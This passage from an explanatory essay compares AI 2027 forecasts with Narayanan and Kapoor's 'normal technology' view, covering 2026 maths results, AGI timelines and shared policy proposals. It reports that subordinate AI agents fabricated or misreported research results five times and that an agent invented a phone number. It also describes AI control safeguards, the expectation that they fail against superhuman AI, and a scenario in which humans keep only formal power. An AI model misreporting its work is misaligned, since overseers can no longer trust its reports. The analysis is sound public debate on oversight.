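**Scientific discovery.** In September 2026, as QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. This wasn't a discovery, because the problem setters already knew the answers. But on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. They include new claims about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

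Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A correct Lean proof shows that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the claim in the paper, that nobody had proved it before, or that it matters. It also doesn't show how much people helped, for example by choosing the question, which is relevant because the forecast was about *independent* discovery.

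If mathematicians confirm that some of these results are new, and the model needed little guidance, the forecast will have failed for mathematics more than two years early. Other sciences may be different, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked judgement, which a proof checker can't supply.

**Strong AGI before 2029.** AI 2027 agreed "only barely" that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Kokotajlo, one of its authors, had changed his mind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he now thinks an intelligence explosion will more likely than not produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Lifland still held the shared view in August, when he told AXRP that his median for AGI was 2035 and might soon move to 2034.

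Kokotajlo was debating Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median forecast for full automation is 2040. Erdil put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 at about 20%. The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different, and that society needed a serious plan in either case.

### Policy, and whether control is enough

The signatories found it easier to agree on policy than on the distant future. They want AI companies to disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and they want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, and that a rapid, secret increase in AI's capabilities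 would be dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect such an increase, but they signed that last point because they think secrecy prevents public oversight in any case.

All five accept that alignment, the problem of getting AI to act in line with human values and expectations, is unsolved. They advise people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and to build safeguards that work even if it is. Such safeguards include monitoring an AI, restricting what it can access, and requiring a person to approve its actions.

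The two sides disagree about how long those safeguards will be enough. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Alexander had disputed this in the AI Futures Project's reply. His co-authors agree that safeguards help with weaker AI but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In AI 2027's darker ending, people still formally approve the AIs' decisions but have little real power, and any country that refuses to put its AIs in charge falls behind.

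Experience with weaker AI is mixed. In the research projects, subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, and the agent supervising them caught every case. In the App Store experiment, both Apple and the researchers, who checked on the agent once a day, missed the invented phone number at first. These were minor errors by systems that weren't trying to deceive anyone, so neither case is a good guide to superhuman AI.

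### What happened to the promised metrics?

The signatories ended by promising to develop metrics that would give an early indication of which of the two futures was coming. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their most important essays, which runs to August 2026, includes no joint metrics. In a January 2026 survey on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland asked readers to predict the year's benchmark scores, revenues, coding uplift and public opinion, but he published it without Narayanan or Kapoor.

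Their agreement makes such metrics hard to design. Both sides expect AI to remain fairly normal until it is close to strong AGI, so most measurements before then would fit either view. One reader of the joint essay asked the AI 2027 side what it would mean if AI did 60 to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the important ideas. By the essay's terms, that would still be normal technology, but it could also be the last stage before the intelligence explosion that AI 2027 expects. The percentage alone wouldn't distinguish the two.

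Narayanan has since stated his position more cautiously. He and Kapoor had said that their thesis held even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk published in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He added that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a Persuasion interview from the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected AI's effects to take "decades, not months or years".

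The closest thing to the promised metrics is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), the project behind both the App Store experiment and the study of AI research. It plans to run a new test of AI on a long, realistic task every month or two. Its members have a range of views about AI's future. Kirgis and colleagues invited people who disagree with them to collaborate on follow-up studies, but nobody from the AI Futures Project co-wrote either of the first two papers.
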